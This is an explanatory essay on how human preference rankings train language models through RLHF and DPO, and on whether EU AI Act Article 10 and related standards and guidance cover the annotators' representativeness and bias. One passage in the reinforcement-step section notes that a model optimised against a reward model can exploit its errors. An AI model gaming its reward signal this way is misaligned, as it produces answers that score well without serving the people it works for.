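# Representativeness and bias examination duties for the people who rank AI outputs

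## How people's rankings train a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Training on a vast body of text makes it fluent, but it may still respond to a question with more questions, or with something false or abusive, because the text contains plenty of each. Companies therefore pay people, here called annotators, to read two or more answers to the same request and pick the best. They then train the model further to give more answers of the kind the annotators picked.

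OpenAI used RLHF for its InstructGPT models in 2022 and then for ChatGPT, and other developers followed. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides that process into imitation of worked examples, training on preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Preference training mostly shapes tone, style and the handling of unsafe requests. No program can check which of two answers about a contested political question is better, so it matters a good deal who ranks them.

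### One comparison from start to finish

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a public data set of people's feedback on many different models. Someone asks whether the model knows who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL names Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 answers that the president is Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and adds that political positions change and a recent source is worth checking. The annotator prefers GPT-4's answer. The training record consists of the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

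That record doesn't include the annotator's reasons. The three fields are the same whether the annotator preferred the second answer because it was right, because it was longer, or because it sounded careful. They also don't show who the annotator was, although a company can store that separately. "Chosen" means only that the annotator judged the answer better than the alternative on the screen. As Lambert points out, both answers can be wrong and the record is still usable.

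The training data also tends to lose how strongly people prefer one output over the other. Many interfaces offer a scale, for instance five steps from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used eight steps, which leaves no midpoint for a tie, but reduced the answers to A or B before training, so a strong preference counted the same as a slight one.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI had a team of about 40 contractors rank between four and nine answers to each prompt (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Each ranking breaks down into pairs, so four answers give six comparisons and nine give 36. The data set covered some 33,000 prompts, and more than 96% of the text was in English.

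### From choices to scores

The next step turns these choices into a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score. It rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the reward of answer A to the given prompt, a single number for how good it is, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. If two answers have the same reward, an annotator is equally likely to pick either. The probability of picking the answer with the higher reward rises to 73% if it leads by one point and 95% if it leads by three. Because only the difference matters, adding ten to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a score of 4 has no meaning on its own.

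Nobody observes the rewards directly. Engineers infer them from the choices, usually by taking a copy of the language model, removing the layer that predicts the next word and putting in one that outputs a single number. They run this model on both answers in each record and adjust it to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

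The loss is about 0.31 when the reward model scores the chosen answer one point above the other, and about 1.31 when it scores it one point below. Training reduces this loss, so each adjustment moves the scores towards the annotators' ranking. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues fitted a reward model this way to people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues later kept the loss but processed all the pairs from one prompt together, because pairs from a single ranking overlap so much that shuffling them into one dataset made the reward model overfit.

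The formula uses a single r for all annotators. Liu and colleagues state the assumption that all annotators share the same underlying preferences, so the same probabilities apply no matter who labels a pair. Real annotators differ in values, care and expertise, and ignoring these differences can bias the estimated reward. If annotators split over a pair of answers because they hold different moral views, the gap between the two scores in the fitted model shrinks. It would also shrink if they all agreed in principle but some clicked carelessly. A minority with a settled view can therefore be outvoted, with the smaller gap as the only trace of their disagreement.

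### The reinforcement step

The annotators' work ends once the reward model is trained. The language model then receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. InstructGPT's training at this stage used about 31,000 prompts without human labels and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization), which keeps each update small.

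A reward model is an imperfect copy of the people behind it, and a language model under pressure to score well can end up exploiting its errors. Developers guard against this by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

total reward = r(answer) − β · log[p_new(answer) / p_start(answer)]

The two probabilities are the ones the model in training and the starting model assign to the same answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times as probable as it was at the start receives a penalty of about 2.3β. The average of the logarithm over the new model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the model from settling on one type of answer and to keep its answers similar to those the reward model was trained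 on.

The penalty makes it harder to trace a model's opinions to its annotators. It limits how far their choices can move the model, and the rest of the model's behavior comes from the original text and the worked examples, so a skew in the finished model may not come from the annotators.

Their influence can still be very large. In the InstructGPT tests, labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was not trained this way. These labelers were the same hired team, though, plus a second group from the same vendors.

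### Two ways of shortening the process

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does away with the separate reward model and the reinforcement step. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, noticed that for any reward function one can write down the model that best satisfies the penalised objective above: take the starting model's probability for each answer, multiply it by e^(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Read backwards, this gives the reward of an answer as β · log[p_new / p_start] plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley–Terry formula only uses the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. What is left is a loss that contains nothing but the probabilities of the two language models:

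loss = −log σ(β · log[p_new(chosen) / p_start(chosen)] − β · log[p_new(rejected) / p_start(rejected)])

DPO uses the same records and also assumes one shared set of preferences. It makes training simpler and requires less computation, but it does not change the annotators' role. It leaves no separate scoring model to inspect afterwards, although anyone with access to both language models can compute the implied scores.

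With AI feedback, a language model reads the two answers and picks one in place of a person, and the rest of the process stays the same. In the best-known version, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, the model compares the answers using principles that people have written. AI feedback is attractive largely because it is cheaper. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while an AI preference costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little systematic bias, while AI data has little noise but a lot of bias. I would treat his claim about human data with caution here, since it holds only if the annotators' own leanings do not all point the same way. How much of each kind the leading developers use is not public, but Lambert reports that many of them still regard human preference data as a competitive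 advantage.

### Four decisions

Developers determine whose preferences end up in the model through four decisions that are separate from the mathematics above. Coyne (2026) identifies these decisions in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a philosophical study of what annotators are for: who the annotators are, what instructions they get, how to check their work, and how to combine their judgments when several people label the same item.

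OpenAI used a screening test to select annotators for InstructGPT. According to Coyne, agreeing with the researchers less than 75% of the time counted against an applicant. Developers may instruct annotators to judge what fits company policy, what most people would find offensive, or what is true to the best of their own knowledge. OpenAI's contractors had to make sure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne fairly objects that nobody could tell from this whether to apply the company's standards, the community's or their own. To check an annotator's judgments, a developer can compare them with its own staff's labels or with other annotators' judgments. To combine the judgments, it can take the majority's choice or keep the share of annotators on each side, which preserves some of the disagreement.

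These decisions interact. A company that recruits widely and then drops everyone who departs from its staff's labels has undone its own recruitment.

### What agreement between annotators measures

Inter-annotator agreement is the usual check on quality. Its simplest form is the percentage of cases in which two annotators make the same choice. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% agreement among the contractors who produced the training data. In the earlier work on summaries, Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other (73%).

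Two people tossing coins would agree on half of all two-way choices, and for that reason researchers often report a figure corrected for chance. Cohen's kappa, for two annotators, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If chance agreement is 50%, the 72.6% above corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to larger groups of raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing labels and graded scales.

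The evidence suggests that screening was not the only reason OpenAI's labelers agreed with each other, since a second group, whom OpenAI had not screened, agreed 77.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had trained on, so preferences evidently carry over from some contractors to others. But the screened and unscreened labelers came through the same two vendors, and the paper describes the result as alignment to the preferences of "a specific group of people" and leaves broader groups of users to later work.

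High agreement among rankers is good only if there is a right answer. On a question of fact, disagreement suggests that someone has made a mistake. But Coyne argues that agreement is the wrong test when the purpose is to find out what a divided population thinks, and that a pool that agreed on everything would be a poor sample of that population.

### Representative pools and diverse pools

The annotator pool is everyone whose judgments enter one data set. It is representative if it roughly matches some reference population in stated characteristics, such as age, sex or region. It is diverse if it contains a wide range of relevant differences, whatever their proportions. If a religious minority makes up 5% of a country, a representative pool of 40 people has about two members of that minority. A diverse pool might have eight, which would misstate the balance of opinion in the country but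 give a much better idea of what the minority's members find offensive.

Whether a developer should aim for a proportionate pool of annotators or a wide-ranging one depends on the annotators' role. Coyne distinguishes three. If annotators extend the developer's own judgment to cases its staff have no time for, the pool needs neither property, and one that resembles the staff may even do the job best. If they supply evidence, proportions matter for learning what the public thinks, while discovering harms that only some people are placed to notice takes a wide range of annotators. In the third role, annotators have a say in their own right, like a small legislature, and their claim to be heard rests on random or representative selection. InstructGPT was closest to the first role, as its developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers.

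The law might not leave that choice to developers. Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the data used to develop systems it classes as high-risk, such as those for hiring or credit scoring, to be "sufficiently representative" and examined for bias. Do those requirements cover the people who rank a model's answers? If so, which population must those people represent, how does a skew among them affect the model's values and refusals, and how can a developer measure and correct it?

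## What Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires of data

Article 10 sets out what the provider of a high-risk AI system must do with its data. A provider is the company that develops the system, or has someone else develop it, and sells it under its own name. The article covers training data, from which a model learns; validation data, which developers use to adjust the model and compare versions; and testing data, which they set aside for a final check. It doesn't mention rankings of model outputs, and lawyers can argue about whether they count as training data. If they do, most of the provisions have a fairly concrete meaning for the people who do the ranking.

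Suppose a company sells recruiters an assistant that reads job applications and writes an assessment of each candidate. To train it, the company paid annotators to pick the better of two assessments of the same candidate. The Act classes hiring as a high-risk use, so the company will have to comply with Article 10.

### Dates and amendments

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and delayed Article 10. The article now applies from 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, it applies from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards for high-risk systems were late, which made compliance more burdensome than the legislators had expected.

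The amendment left the wording of paragraphs 2 to 4 unchanged from 2024, as shown in the European Commission's *Article 10*, the consolidated text as at 27 July 2026. It replaced paragraph 5, which allowed providers to process special-category data such as ethnicity or religion to find and correct bias, with a wider permission in a new Article 4a. If a system involves no training, paragraph 6 applies the rules only to its testing data.

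### The practices a provider must have

Paragraph 2 requires the provider to have "data governance and management practices" that suit the system's intended purpose, and points (a) to (h) list what those practices must cover.

Points (a) and (b) cover design choices, methods of collection and the origin of the data. For rankings, the design choices would include how many assessments appear on the screen, whether annotators can declare a tie, and what the instructions tell them to look for. Origin is harder. A job application comes from an applicant, but a ranking comes from whoever did the ranking, so on a natural reading the provider would have to know something about its annotators. It could also give the name of the vendor that supplied them and leave it at that. Annex IV of the Act, on technical documentation, goes a little further. As AESIA's *Data and data governance guideline* (2025)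 explains, the provider must describe, where relevant, how it obtained and selected its training data and what labelling procedures it followed. (AESIA is Spain's supervisory agency for AI.)

Point (c) lists annotation, labelling, cleaning and aggregation among the ways of preparing data. This description fits a company that already holds ten years of job applications and pays someone to mark the suitable candidates. With preference data, there is nothing to prepare until an annotator has chosen the better of two pieces of text. Cleaning would presumably include dropping annotators who often disagree with the rest.

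AESIA illustrates "aggregation" in point (c) with a factory that uses its daily production records to calculate the average number of parts each employee makes. In ordinary language, the word also covers turning five annotators' votes on a pair of assessments into a single label, and nothing in point (c) excludes this. If point (c) is read this way, a provider that keeps the choice of three annotators and discards the choice of the other two would need a practice that covers this step.

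For rankings, point (d) may be the most demanding of the eight. It requires the provider to formulate its assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". A click on the left-hand assessment comes without a reason, so the provider has to decide whether it measures accuracy, fairness to the candidate, fit with company policy or good writing. The provider also has to decide whether the click represents the view of the company, recruiters or the public. Instructions as vague on this as the ones Coyne criticised at OpenAI would cause problems under point (d). A provider that uses the Bradley–Terry formula would also have to state the formula's assumption that preferences are shared, although point (d) does not require the assumption to be true.

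Point (e) is about having enough suitable data, and point (h) is about identifying gaps. If the assistant will assess nurses and none of the annotators has hired one, the provider should notice that gap. But point (h) covers only gaps that prevent compliance with the Act, so the provider has to work out what the other provisions require before it can tell whether a gap counts.

### Bias examination and what follows from it

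Point (f) requires the provider to examine its data for possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Many biases fall outside that list, such as a preference among annotators for long assessments, which teaches the assistant to write long ones without affecting anyone's rights. But if annotators prefer assessments that treat a career break as a warning sign, the assistant may put women at a disadvantage, because women take more career breaks, and that could amount to indirect sex discrimination. The provider cannot wait for proof of harm, since the threshold is "likely".

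The examination covers bias in the data, whatever its source. An annotator pool with equal numbers of men and women might still be suspicious of career breaks, while a lopsided pool might not. The pool's make-up can suggest where to look for bias, but a provider who checks only that has not examined the rankings.

Point (f) puts particular weight on cases "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". In predictive policing, the usual example, more patrols in a district lead to more recorded crime there, which leads to more patrols. Preference training can produce a similar loop when developers repeat it, because annotators rank the model's answers and the model trained on those rankings writes the next batch. If the first round made warnings about career breaks common, annotators in the second round may have to choose between two assessments that both contain one, so neither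 choice can correct the pattern.

Under point (g) the provider must take "appropriate measures" to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases it has identified under point (f). This duty is weak because Article 10 does not say how deep the examination must go or how large a difference counts, and a provider that examines its data superficially will find few biases to mitigate. AESIA treats bias analysis as compulsory in every case but says there is no general answer to whether a provider should correct an imbalance it finds. That position is reasonable for imbalances in general, but it is hard to reconcile with point (g) when the imbalance is likely to lead to unlawful discrimination.

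### The properties the data must have

Under paragraph 3, data sets have to be relevant to the system's intended purpose and "sufficiently representative" for it. The same sentence adds that they must be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible", a phrase that the Act places just before those two requirements.

Because of its position in the sentence, "to the best extent possible" applies only to errors and completeness, so a provider that did its best has a defence if some records turn out to be wrong or missing. The data must still be "sufficiently" representative for the purpose, and the cost or difficulty of recruiting annotators does not excuse a shortfall. Relevance is not qualified at all. The Commission's summary of the article drops both qualifiers and calls for data sets that are "relevant, representative, and free of errors", although the Commission warns that its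 summaries are not binding. That version would be unworkable for rankings, because nobody can say what counts as an error when two careful annotators disagree about which assessment is fairer.

The provider has more discretion over "intended purpose" than over any other phrase in the article, because the provider defines that purpose. A company that sells its assistant only for hiring warehouse staff in Spain needs data suited to that use. If it offers the same assistant for all hiring in the EU, it needs much broader data.

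Paragraph 3 also requires data sets to have "the appropriate statistical properties", including, where applicable, for the people on whom the provider intends customers to use the system. In the example, these people are the job applicants, not the annotators or the recruiters who operate the assistant. This requirement is the closest Article 10 comes to naming a reference population.

The requirement fairly clearly means that the applications should include older candidates, disabled candidates and so on in sensible numbers. For the rankings, it could mean only that the candidates in the assessments should resemble future applicants, or also that the people who choose between the assessments should resemble future applicants. The wording fits the narrower reading more easily, since a data set can cover applicants well even if no applicant has ranked anything. The wider reading depends on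 the argument that preference data are a sample of opinions, and that a group is missing from the sample if its opinions are missing.

Recital 67 gives that argument some support because it applies the quality requirements to data sets "including the labels", although recitals only explain a law and are not binding. If a label only identifies the animal in a picture as a cat, it is hard to see what would make it representative, beyond being correct. But when a label records which of two assessments somebody preferred, it makes sense to ask whose preferences the labels represent. The drafters were probably thinking of the first kind of label. Still, a provider who wanted to exclude rankings from the representativeness test would have to explain why "including the labels" does not cover them.

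The last sentence of paragraph 3 allows a provider to meet these requirements with a combination of data sets. The recruitment company could keep a skewed set of rankings and add another from the groups it had missed. This is practical, but it can meet the requirement formally without correcting the skew. Suppose the company has 30,000 comparisons from its original pool and adds 2,000 from annotators over 50. Training minimises the average loss over all 32,000, so the added comparisons carry about 6% of the weight. Whether 6% is enough depends on what share of annotators should be over 50 and how much their choices differ from those of other annotators.

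Paragraph 4 adds that, "to the extent required by the intended purpose", data sets must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which customers will use the system. This is the most direct reason in the provisions to consider where annotators live. An annotator who has never worked in Germany may not know what a *Meisterbrief*, a master craftsman's certificate, is worth to an employer there, and may prefer an assessment that overlooks it. But local knowledge does not make annotators representative, since five experienced German recruiters could supply that knowledge and still represent hardly anyone.

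### How standards would fill in the words

A provider can't tell from words such as "sufficiently" and "appropriate" exactly what Article 10 requires. The EU usually addresses this kind of problem with harmonised standards, which are technical documents that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. These standards are voluntary, but once the Commission has published a reference to one in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a system built to it meets the legal requirements it covers. A joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, two of these bodies, is drafting two standards for Article 10, prEN 18284 on the quality and governance of data sets and prEN 18283 on bias.

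*CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) outlines the draft standards on data sets and on bias as they stood in June 2025. Davenport convenes the working group that writes them. The data-set draft had one chapter on methods for raw data and another on methods for annotations, each with sections on removing bias and on poisoning (deliberate tampering). The bias draft also treated raw data and annotations separately, with sections for each on reducing bias and on limiting its impact.

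The division is useful for preference data. The recruitment company could start with a balanced set of applications and still end up with biased rankings, which a check of the applications alone would miss. However, a provider could test its rankings by comparing how assessments of men and women fare, without asking who did the ranking. The outlines consist of headings, and neither they nor the published scopes mention the make-up of the annotator pool. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, prEN 18284 will define metrics for representativeness, and a requirement on the make-up of the pool could go there. Davenport was still asking for help with measuring bias.

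DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards institute's page for the project, gives the scope of the bias draft, which refers to bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". A deployer is an organisation that uses the system. This wording could matter a good deal for rankings. Suppose the company's instructions tell annotators to prefer cautious assessments of anyone with a career break. The company wanted the resulting skew. The scope also ties the draft to the AI Act, and Article 10(2)(f) has no exception for intended bias, so the company would still have to examine it. If the finished standard left out intended skews, following it would give the company no protection on that point.

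Both drafts are late. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), from the European Trade Union Confederation, reported in February that experts had gone through them at a three-day workshop in Delft. The plan was to send them to the Commission by 15 June, before the public enquiry, in which national standards bodies comment and vote. DIN now lists the bias draft, prEN 18283:2026, as a draft standard dated November 2026, which suggests that it is at or near the enquiry stage. The committee's draft on quality management failed to win enough votes at that stage, in an enquiry that closed in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments.

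The standard's coverage of annotators might not improve even if the enquiry succeeds. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional rule for the AI Act drafts: if the enquiry result is positive, the committee can skip the final vote, publish the standard, and address the comments in the next version. A critic who used the enquiry to request text on annotator pools might therefore have to wait for the second edition. ETUC had proposed more guidance on mitigating bias earlier, during a five-week consultation on a working draft, according to CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act*. By late October 2026, CEN-CENELEC had published a headline describing the AI Act standards as on the "final stretch" before publication.

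Until then, providers have little European material to rely on. *Standardised bias?* notes that the committee's existing documents, including a technical specification on unwanted bias in classification and regression, are recommendations, not standards.

### What Spain's guide says about labelling

AESIA wrote its non-binding guideline for use until the standards are available. It drew on a pilot scheme in which companies tried out compliance with the regulators' help. AESIA last revised the guideline in December 2025, before the July amendments, and plans to update it.

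The AESIA guideline describes four ways to get labels. Using staff gives the provider the most control but takes the most internal resources. Outside experts cost more and suit large volumes at short notice. Crowdsourcing over the web may be the cheapest and most efficient option, but quality is less certain, no contractor is accountable for mistakes, and an attacker could insert poisoned labels. The fourth option is automatic labelling, with people checking a random and representative sample of the results. AI feedback would presumably fall into this category. "Representative" here refers to the records in the sample, and AESIA does not discuss who should check them.

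One of AESIA's examples, a system that recommends employees for promotion, is close to the recruitment assistant. Someone has to review past cases and mark who deserved promotion, and AESIA suggests that the company's data scientists could do this after agreeing criteria with the human resources department. It does not ask whether the data scientists resemble the workforce, or whether other people might judge merit differently. Elsewhere it warns that training such a system on records of managers from 1900 to 2000 would lead it to promote men. The guideline therefore addresses skew among the people the data describe much more than skew among the people who judge them.

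AESIA lists labellers' cognitive biases as a source of bias, recommends evaluating the labellers as well as the labels, and says "it might be helpful to understand the diversity and goals" of annotators. This is about the closest that official guidance on Article 10 comes to addressing the annotator pool, and it is only a suggestion. The remedies AESIA then proposes mostly concern quality: clear instructions, screening, and test questions with known answers. On contested judgments, test questions would select annotators who agree with whoever wrote the answers. AESIA also proposes having several experts assess the same item where labels depend on expert opinion, which would at least reveal disagreement.

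The guideline's formulas show the same gap. AESIA takes them from ISO/IEC 5259-2, part of an international series of standards on data quality for machine learning. "Class labelling accuracy" is the number of items with the wrong label divided by the number of all items, so 40 wrong labels in 1,000 give 0.04. (Despite the name, lower is better.) The calculation needs a correct label for each item, and a contested preference has none. The "representativeness ratio" is odder still:

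representativeness ratio = relevant attributes in the sample / all attributes in the sample

If a company records ten facts about each applicant and eight are relevant, the ratio of relevant facts to recorded facts is 0.8, whether women make up 50% of the applicants or 5%. The ratio therefore cannot be used to tell whether an annotator pool is representative.

A measure that AESIA lists under completeness would do better. It divides the number of times a value occurs by the expected number. If a pool of 40 annotators should contain 16 people over 50 and contains 12, the result is 0.75. The company would first need to know its annotators' ages and choose a reference population, and the formula doesn't help with either task. CEN put another part of the series, on how organisations should manage data quality, out for European enquiry early in 2025 as *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-4* (2025).

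### China regulates the annotators directly

China has had a rule specifically about annotation since August 2023. Article 8 of its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services applies when a provider uses human annotators to develop such a service. The provider must write clear, specific and workable annotation rules, assess the quality of the annotations and check a sample for accuracy. It must also train the annotators, partly to make them more aware of the law, and supervise them to make sure they follow the rules.

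Article 8 does not specify who the annotators should be or which population they should resemble. Other articles of the Measures are closer to the EU's concerns, but they cover data, not annotators. Article 7 requires providers to make training data more diverse, truthful, accurate and objective, and Article 4 requires them to prevent discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, belief, sex and age, including when they select training data. A later national standard on the security of data annotation for generative AI, GB/T 45674-2025, was issued in 2025. It sets requirements for annotation platforms, rules, annotators and the checking of results, but has no heading on representativeness.

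A Chinese inspector can ask for the training records and the results of the accuracy checks. An inspector applying Article 10 would have the much harder task of deciding whether a few dozen people's choices were sufficiently representative, and of whom. The Chinese approach also has a different effect, because the better a company trains its annotators to apply one set of rules, the less their own backgrounds should show in the rankings.

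## Whether the duties reach preference data

Article 10 affects the people who rank a model's answers only if their rankings count as training, validation or testing data and the company that relies on those rankings is the provider of a high-risk AI system. No court has interpreted the article, which will not apply before December 2027, and no official guidance appears to address preference data by name. Whether the article covers such data is therefore a matter of interpreting its wording, and the interpretations given here without a named source have no official standing.

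### Rankings as training data

Article 3 of the Act defines training data as data used to train an AI system "through fitting its learnable parameters", which are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. That wording is unchanged in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act that marks the July changes. Validation data are used to evaluate the trained system and to tune its "non-learnable parameters and its learning process". A non-learnable parameter is a setting that the developers choose, such as β, the strength of the penalty in RLHF. Testing data are for an independent evaluation that confirms the system's expected performance before it goes on the market.

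All three definitions depend on how a company uses the data. A company might take 30,000 comparisons that the same annotators produced in the same week, fit its model to 27,000 of them, use 2,000 to choose β and keep 1,000 for a final check. Article 10 covers all three kinds of data when the company trains a model, so the company gains little by arguing about which kind it has. The distinction matters much more if the company does no training.

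With DPO, the rankings are training data on any sensible reading, because engineers fit the language model's own parameters to them directly.

RLHF leaves more room for doubt, because engineers fit only the reward model to the rankings and then fit the language model to the reward model's scores. A provider could argue that the rankings don't train the system on the market, because the definition refers to an AI system and "its" parameters, and the reward model is a development tool that customers usually don't receive.

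The argument is probably wrong. The words "through fitting" do not require the fitting to happen in one step, and companies collect these rankings to change the language model. If the annotators had preferred other answers, the scores and the final parameters would have been different. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the same objective as RLHF, so a rule that covered only one of them would make people's legal protection depend on the choice of algorithm. Any provider could then avoid Article 10 by putting an extra model between its data and its product. Some products also keep the reward model after launch, using it to score several answers from the language model and show the customer the highest-scoring one. In those products, the reward model's parameters are part of the system, so the provider's argument fails even if the fitting must happen in one step.

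Even if a provider won the argument, its rankings might still count as validation data, since they help to tune the language model's learning process. This position is weaker, because the definition of validation data also mentions evaluating "the trained AI system", and the rankings are normally made before a trained system exists.

Other writers treat human judgments as training data without much discussion. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, list preference pairs alongside labelled data as data used to adapt a model, and link the kind of data to what a company should document about its origin. Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues (2024), in *AI Act for the Working Programmer*, imagine a university that ranks applicants with a language model. The model compares two applicants at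 a time, and its developers have fine-tuned it (trained it further for this one task) on five years of the admission board's ratings. Hermanns and colleagues apply Article 10's rules on training data to this system and do not treat it as a problem that the data are people's verdicts.

The Act also exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system goes on the market. But rankings collected for a prototype still have to meet Article 10's conditions if the company trains the launched version on them, because Article 10 requires the provider to have developed the finished product on suitable data.

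### What the developer of a general-purpose model has to document

Article 10 places no duties on annotators or on the vendors that employ them. It also places none on a laboratory (a company that trains a general-purpose model) if it only supplies the model for others to build on. The Act regulates such models in a separate chapter, mostly by requiring documentation, and those rules have applied to new models since August 2025.

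| Document | Who can read it | Contents on data | Contents on bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 53(1)(a), Annex XI) | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Type and origin of the data, how the laboratory obtained, selected and cleaned them, and how many there are | Methods for detecting identifiable biases, "where applicable" |
| Information for companies that build on the model (Article 53(1)(b), Annex XII) | Those companies | Type and origin of the data and how the laboratory curated them | No specific item |
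| Public summary of training content (Article 53(1)(d)) | Anyone | The main data collections and a description of other sources | No specific item |

Preference data fall under the general terms in the table, so a laboratory should at least tell the authorities that it used them and how it got them. None of the three entries mentions the annotators' age, country or politics. The entry on bias in Annex XI is much weaker than Article 10(2)(f), because it calls only for a description of the laboratory's methods. A laboratory that has never looked for bias in its rankings has little to describe, but it has not obviously broken a rule.

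The most direct reference to this stage of training applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. For these models, Annex XI also requires a description of how the laboratory adapted the model, including by alignment and fine-tuning. That description would cover RLHF and DPO as techniques.

The public summary follows a template from the AI Office. Hermanns and colleagues explain that it is meant to help authors and other rights holders work out whether somebody has infringed their rights. A list of data sets made for that purpose could include a set of rankings without showing who did the ranking. They also point out that laboratories that release a model under a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare the other two documents unless the model poses systemic risk.

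The Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary guide to complying with these duties, includes a Model Documentation Form. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) write in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that the form largely follows the two annexes and that companies building on a model still see only a limited part of the documentation. Details about annotators may therefore be available to inspectors on request but not to these companies.

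The Code's safety chapter requires more than documents, but it is unlikely to reach annotators' biases. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how the chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Laboratories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also assess any other risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, significantly affects the EU market or society, and spreads at scale. A political skew in a model used by millions would certainly spread, but it would hardly be specific to advanced capabilities, since a smaller model trained on the same rankings could have the same skew. A laboratory could reasonably leave it out, although Gardhouse and colleagues note that it is uncertain whether a risk must meet all three criteria.

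The European Parliament and Council acknowledged in July that harmful biases can also arise in models outside the high-risk rules. They allowed developers to process sensitive data to find such biases, but did not require them to look for these biases.

A laboratory can still come under Article 10 through its own products. If it sells a hiring assistant, it has to comply with both sets of rules. Less obviously, it can also come under Article 10 by selling a general-purpose system, such as a chatbot. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, such a system will count as high-risk if high-risk uses are reasonably foreseeable and the provider has not expressly and consistently excluded them, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq (2026). Gardhouse and colleagues add that a disclaimer in the terms of service will not be enough if the provider's other materials suggest that such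 uses are feasible.

If the final guidelines keep that part of the draft, a laboratory that advertises its chatbot to human resources departments would be the provider of a high-risk system. Article 10 would then apply to the chatbot's preference data, which at a large laboratory may be the same rankings used to train its main model. No other part of the current rules would bring so many annotators under Article 10. The guidelines will not be binding, but authorities will probably use them as a benchmark. A laboratory can avoid the high-risk classification by clearly excluding hiring in everything it publishes about the product.

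### Building on somebody else's model

Companies that make hiring tools often build them around a laboratory's model. The company is then the provider of the high-risk system and is responsible for its compliance. Lawyers disagree about whether the company's duties for "training data" under Article 10 cover the data the laboratory used to train the model.

Gardhouse and colleagues describe a narrow reading, in which the term covers only the data that the company uses for fine-tuning, and a broad one that also includes the data used to train the underlying model. They argue that Article 10's rule on the origin of data can support the broad reading for personal data, because European data protection authorities may expect organisations that use a model to check whether its developer obtained such data lawfully. This reasoning is hard to apply to preference data because it concerns personal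 data that remain in the model, whereas the worry about annotators is that a model has learned their tastes, which don't identify any of them.

Hermanns and colleagues support the broad reading on more general grounds. The quality that Article 10 demands depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the same whether the company trained a model from scratch or took one from a laboratory. If providers were responsible only for the parts they developed themselves, the applicants would lose protection. Hermanns and colleagues accept that the broad reading creates a serious practical problem, since the company probably cannot check how the laboratory trained its model.

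Punzi and colleagues instead assume that a recruitment system uses a laboratory's model without further training. They developed a checklist for such systems with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Under Article 10, the checklist covers only testing data, because paragraph 6 of that article applies the data rules to testing data alone when developing a system involves no "techniques involving the training of AI models".

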